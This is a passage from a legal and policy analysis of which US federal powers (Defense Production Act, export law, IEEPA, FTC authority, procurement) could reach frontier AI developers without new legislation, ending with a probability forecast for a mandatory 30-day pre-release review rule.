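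Besides being large enough, the service has to be an "online search engine". The DSA defines this as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. At the start of 2026 the European Commission had not designated ChatGPT and was still assessing it.

When ChatGPT searches the web, it fits much of the Digital Services Act (DSA) definition of an online search engine, and "any format" seems broad enough to include a written paragraph. The word "intermediary" is harder to satisfy, since it suggests a service that passes on other people's information, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. The same difficulty arises under Section 230, except that treating the information as other people's would give a developer immunity in the United States, while in Europe it would help bring the service under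 the DSA.

The Commission could also classify only the search feature, which is what OpenAI's figure covers. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a poem isn't searching websites. But users move between search and other uses in one conversation, so it would be difficult to assess the risks of each separately.

A designated company must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including risks to minors, and pay for independent audits. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can challenge its designation in court, but in 2025 the EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their designations as very large online platforms.

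## Forecasting which federal powers can reach frontier AI without new legislation

The lawsuits over chatbots concern harm that has allegedly already happened. With frontier models, federal officials mostly want to act earlier, by learning what a developer is training, testing the model before outsiders can use it, and perhaps delaying or blocking its release. Congress has passed no statute for this, so officials have to find an existing power that covers these steps.

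### How far the crypto record transfers

When the SEC began bringing crypto cases, it already regulated the securities markets, and its statute contained a catch-all term, "investment contract," that judges had been applying for seventy years. No agency has either advantage with frontier AI. The powers that might cover AI models are spread across several departments, and most depend on a word that Congress chose for another purpose. The closest to a catch-all term is "unfair" in the FTC Act, which in this setting means unfair to consumers.

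AI disputes also involve national security far more often than the crypto cases did, and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon extra deference for that reason when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Free-speech claims, however, help the companies. They hardly featured in the crypto cases, but Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and a developer can also argue that a model or its output is protected speech.

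Companies also have less time to fight. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, which left most of its business running, but negotiated over the export letter, which did not. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies clearly have more incentive to negotiate when a measure does more damage in its first week, which makes a court ruling less likely.

Courts will probably be as slow with frontier AI as they were with crypto, and a new administration will probably again be able to drop a dispute before anyone resolves it. Judges will probably also treat a model's weights, access to the model and its answers as separate objects, as they did with tokens and the sales of those tokens.

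### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, lets the President direct private industry for national defense. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Act's Title VII power to demand information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and on very large computing clusters. Companies would also have had to report their safety-test results and how they protected the model weights. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day.

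Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets Commerce collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, which includes studying whether industry can meet the military's needs. The best argument for a rule requiring AI developers to report safety tests is that Commerce has long sent mandatory surveys to defense-related industries, though a permanent reporting duty looks more like safety regulation than a survey, which is the best argument against it. The risk from a major-questions challenge is modest, because companies would only have to answer questions. Judge Rakoff made a similar point about securities law when he rejected Terraform's major-questions argument.

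Title I of the Defense Production Act is much stronger. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in it. One lets the government require a company to fill government orders first, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The other lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary and require companies to accept contracts. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have barely used it since.

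Hegseth was probably threatening to use this second power against Anthropic in February 2026. The law firm Jones Walker called the threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. Hegseth did not carry it out and instead labeled the company a supply chain risk. That label is hard to reconcile with the threat, because the government would have been compelling access to a product it also called too dangerous to buy.

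If Hegseth had demanded Claude without the contractual limits, the dispute would have been about whether that was the same product on new terms or one that Anthropic doesn't sell. The government could argue that the weights would stay the same, and Anthropic could argue that its limits are part of the service. By default, Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

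A demand to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts might still refuse, as a magistrate judge in New York did when the FBI wanted to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though that case involved a statute that gave the government less power.

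Congress wrote Title I to get supplies to the military, so it is a poor basis for keeping a model from the public. Before using it to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is "scarce and critical". A finished model is hard to call scarce because it costs almost nothing to copy. Rationing the computing power that runs the model would be easier to defend, since that is scarcer. A general approval requirement would also face a high risk under the major questions doctrine, because it would turn a power to obtain products into a power to withhold them.

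Any AI policy that relies on either power also depends on Congress, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress extended the deadline by only eight months, to September 30, 2026.

Congress may narrow the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would limit Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the Act against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it.

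### Export law and emergency powers

Export law is the strongest candidate for controlling the models themselves. The government has to show an "export," which is easy when a developer sends weights abroad and doubtful when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to control technology, so a license requirement for weights carries little risk under the major questions doctrine. That risk rises as the controls expand toward every use of every model.

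IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, applies only to foreign interests in property, and the threat has to come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The best argument for using it on frontier AI is that foreign hackers use American models and foreign customers pay for them. But the danger in a new American model comes largely from the model itself, which Americans built in the United States, and IEEPA exempts informational materials. Since the tariff decision, a president who used IEEPA to require licenses for domestic model releases would face a high risk of losing under the major questions doctrine, unless the Court exempted foreign affairs statutes from it.

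IEEPA fits foreign technology and foreign customers better. In 2024 the Commerce Department used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and it could try to ban access to a Chinese model the same way. In January 2024 the department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The Biden administration didn't finish that rule either, but the rule had a sounder legal basis than a general control on American models because every transaction it covered involved a foreigner.

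### The FTC and government contracts

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The best precedent for applying this test to AI is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The FTC sued the hotel chain Wyndham for weak security after hackers stole payment-card details from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that Congress wouldn't have passed narrower data-security laws if it thought the FTC already had general power over data security. The Third Circuit rejected this argument. An AI developer that released a model after its own tests showed a serious danger to users could expect a similar suit.

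The argument is weaker when the danger is to national security rather than to customers. The FTC also usually acts after a company has done something wrong, and its orders have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security program, because the order didn't tell the company what to do. An order to "test models adequately" would have the same defect. The major-questions risk is low in a suit against one developer, but a rule requiring FTC approval for every model would almost certainly fail.

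Procurement is the simplest route because the government can choose what it buys. An agency could contractually require 30 days of testing before it accepts a new model. On June 5, 2026, President Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

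The government's legal authority is less certain when it uses contracts to control what a company does for other customers. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set purchasing policy to promote an "economical and efficient" system. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit held that this authority covered President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors, reasoning that lower prices would save the government money. But three appeals courts ruled against President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees, and the Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine.

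A clause that made a contractor delay its public releases would fall between these cases. The government could argue that it needs to find flaws before attackers can use the same model against its systems. The contractor could argue that the public release is unrelated to the purchase, and might add a free-speech claim. The major-questions risk is low for a condition on what the government buys but considerable for one on public releases.

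The table below gives a rough judgment of what each power could support under the law as of December 2026, assuming Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

| Power | Reports to the government | Testing before release | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Doubtful | Possible for models the military orders | Unlikely |
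| Export law | Probably, about exports | Possible as a license condition | Probably for weights sent abroad, uncertain for remote access |
| IEEPA | Probably, about foreign customers | Unlikely for American models | Possible for foreign models |
| FTC unfairness power | Yes, by order to particular companies | Possible as a remedy after a violation | Very unlikely |
| Procurement | Yes, from contractors | Yes, for what the government buys | Unlikely for public releases |

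### The voluntary framework

The government has obtained more by asking than the table suggests. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies on June 2 to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developers and the government would choose those partners together. Trump cited no particular statute and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

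An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. According to Lawfare, the disclaimer came out of a fight over whether the review would stay voluntary. The 30 days run to a model's release to partners, not to the public, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that nothing in the order limits how long a model can stay with partners alone. The leading companies might not mind, since this could protect their position. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the order.

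Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic the export letter. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, uses these events as its main evidence and argues, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary approval system.

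OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with its planned open launch, because it faced a request and not a licensing requirement. But it had just watched a competitor lose its products within hours, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. Agreeing delayed the launch by only 12 days, a small loss compared with the risk of refusing.

Officials finished the framework around August 1 and showed it to selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* notes that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

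Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the records on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority among the things it wants. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which cites the government's index.

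Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI laboratories, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. So the government was regularly approving developers' customers, which supports Conner's description better than the OpenAI episode alone. The record the government cites for its legal authority is a draft executive order from nine days before Trump signed the final one.

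The government also withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified material. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official in August defended keeping the text private by saying that unclassified documents needn't be broadcast to everyone. The government may have classified some of the text, or the official may have been speaking loosely. The judge in the records case will have to consider the exemptions but won't have to decide whether the framework is lawful.

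### How informal pressure avoids the courts

A request is not a final agency action, so a company has nothing to challenge unless it refuses and the government punishes it. If the punishment comes under export law, ordinary judicial review isn't available. Outsiders such as customers or excluded competitors have trouble proving that the government, rather than the developer, caused their loss. Protect Democracy's complaint describes a simpler obstacle: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

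The Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against government pressure that involved no formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and mentioned prosecution. The Court held that this was censorship. The publishers brought that case after their distributor gave in, so a customer or partner of an AI developer that gave in to similar pressure might conceivably sue too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), however, the Court rejected a suit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused the removal of their posts. An AI case would also have to involve speech, which may be hard to show for a customer who wants a coding model sooner.

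Threats can work even when the legal power behind them is weak. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth only needed his threat to be credible enough to change behavior. Legal uncertainty helps the government here because the company bears the cost of finding out who is right.

### Whether to wait for Congress

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) concludes that a licensing system for frontier models needs a new statute, because of the major questions doctrine and the rule that agencies get their power from Congress. Just Security agrees that courts would quickly block mandatory permits that had no plausible basis in statute. Conner also wants Congress to act, but accepts that presidents may need a temporary power, with disclosure and access to courts, to restrict a dangerous model.

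Others, such as Khawam on export controls and Rozenshtein on the government's right to be served before other customers, think existing powers are enough for narrower steps, which is compatible with Mark and Scher's argument about licensing. The disagreement is about when a series of narrow steps becomes a licensing system. Sending an is-informed letter to one company is a narrow step, but sending one for every new model would be licensing with less procedure.

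Abramowicz and Duffy argue that courts should not apply old statutes to a major new technology until Congress has studied it. The International Center for Law & Economics takes a milder position in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). It welcomes the rejection of mandatory licensing but warns that the voluntary review could become a gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

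Waiting is risky because Congress usually legislates after a disaster. Mark and Scher cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think that pattern may be fatal with a system more capable than people. If they are right about the danger, waiting is much less attractive than it was for crypto, where the losses were mostly money. But a severe danger doesn't give an agency a power that Congress never granted. General licensing probably needs new legislation, while controls on weights, reports and government purchases probably do not.

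### Forecast: a mandatory 30-day review under export law

The hardest case for that view is a compulsory version of the voluntary framework, which the Commerce Department might issue in 2027. A developer would have to give the government 30 days of exclusive access to any model above a set level of ability before letting a foreign person use it. The developer could then release the model unless Commerce objected. Nearly every public release reaches foreigners, so the rule would cover nearly every frontier release.

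Under the Export Control Reform Act, "export" includes sending an item out of the country and releasing technology to a foreigner inside it. Commerce could argue that the word "includes" leaves room for more, and amend its regulations to add remote access. That would avoid the conflict with its own definitions that weakened the June letter. Opponents could reply that in both of the statute's examples the foreigner ends up with the item or the technology, whereas a user of a remote model receives only answers. The House's vote on remote access is weak evidence for this narrower reading. The government has perhaps a 40% chance of establishing that "export" covers remote access.

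A judge might never reach the merits of a challenge to the rule, because the challenger would have to argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited that argument to cases where an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared it to a Hail Mary pass. A court might still find a way around this limit for a rule this important. The government's chance of winning on this ground alone seems to be about 35%.

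The rule classifies the service, so a developer could escape it by checking citizenship and releasing a model only to Americans, though it would lose its foreign customers and probably many Americans who wouldn't bother to prove their status. A rule limited to weights would have a much firmer basis and would not affect most public releases.

**3. Does anyone control it?** The developer controls a closed model and can wait 30 days. For open-weight models, the rule could bind only American developers, and only before they publish, while foreign developers could release without asking. Challengers could argue that the rule burdens American companies without keeping dangerous models from anyone, though this gap doesn't make the rule unlawful.

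**4. Is the question major?** Companies would first argue that it is because of the money involved. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion, compared with $430 billion for the student loan cancellation that the Court blocked. But not all of this spending is for AI, and companies would lose very little of it to a 30-day wait.

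The government would count only the cost of the delay. If a new model would earn $1 billion in its first month and the old model would earn $800 million in that month, a one-month delay costs $200 million. Across twenty frontier releases a year, the cost would be $4 billion. That is still a large sum, but far below the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case.

The other signs are mixed. In the government's favor, Commerce already licenses exports, the Act is recent, and a 1995 executive order allows up to 90 days for an ordinary license application. But the department has never required safety testing before a product's release, and bills on both remote access and frontier models were pending in 2026. The government has also lost seven of eight well-known Supreme Court disputes over a newly claimed power, from tobacco to tariffs. The four crypto companies that raised the major questions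 doctrine all lost, but they were resisting individual lawsuits, while this program would cover a whole industry.

Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, so challengers would again need two votes from Kagan's group. Those justices might find it easier to accept a license requirement under a statute about licenses than a tariff under a statute that never mentions tariffs. If the government has already persuaded the Court that remote access can be an export, it has about a 75% chance of defeating a challenge based on the doctrine.

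**5. Did the agency act properly?** The Administrative Procedure Act wouldn't require Commerce to take public comments. The constitutional claims are a greater threat to the rule. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that licensed films had to decide promptly and ensure a quick ruling from a judge. A fixed 30-day limit meets the first condition, but the exemption from ordinary judicial review, which helps the rule on the first question, makes the second condition hard to meet.

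Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a license to publish the source code of his encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him on First Amendment grounds in 1999, partly because the rules set no firm deadline for licensing decisions and provided no real judicial review. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. The panel had limited its ruling to source code, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. They also expect courts to allow an approval system with proper safeguards. The government has about an 80% chance of winning on such First Amendment claims.

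The table combines these estimates. The government survives the statutory challenge if the court never reaches the statutory question, or if the court reaches it and the government wins on both the definition and the doctrine. The government must also survive the constitutional claims.

| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited review keeps the court from the statutory question | 25% | 35% | 45% |
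| Otherwise, remote access can be an export | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| If so, the doctrine doesn't block the rule | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| The rule survives the constitutional claims | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| **The rule survives review** | **32%** | **44%** | **57%** |

In the middle column, 65% × 40% × 75% is about 20%. Adding the 35% gives about 55%, and 80% of that is 44%, so a fair range is 30% to 55%. The steps aren't fully independent, because a judge who worries about national security will lean toward the government on all of them. A new jailbreak or cyberattack just before the ruling would raise the estimate, and evidence that officials had used the review to punish a critic would lower it. A narrower rule covering only weights sent abroad would have perhaps an 80% chance.

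These figures assume that someone sues and pursues the case to a final judgment, which is less likely than not. Companies that already accept a voluntary 30-day review would gain little by fighting a compulsory one, unless Commerce began to refuse releases. An open-weight developer or a small company without trusted-partner status would have more reason to sue but less money to do it. The rule would probably stay in force during a lawsuit, because judges are reluctant to suspend national-security measures before a final judgment.
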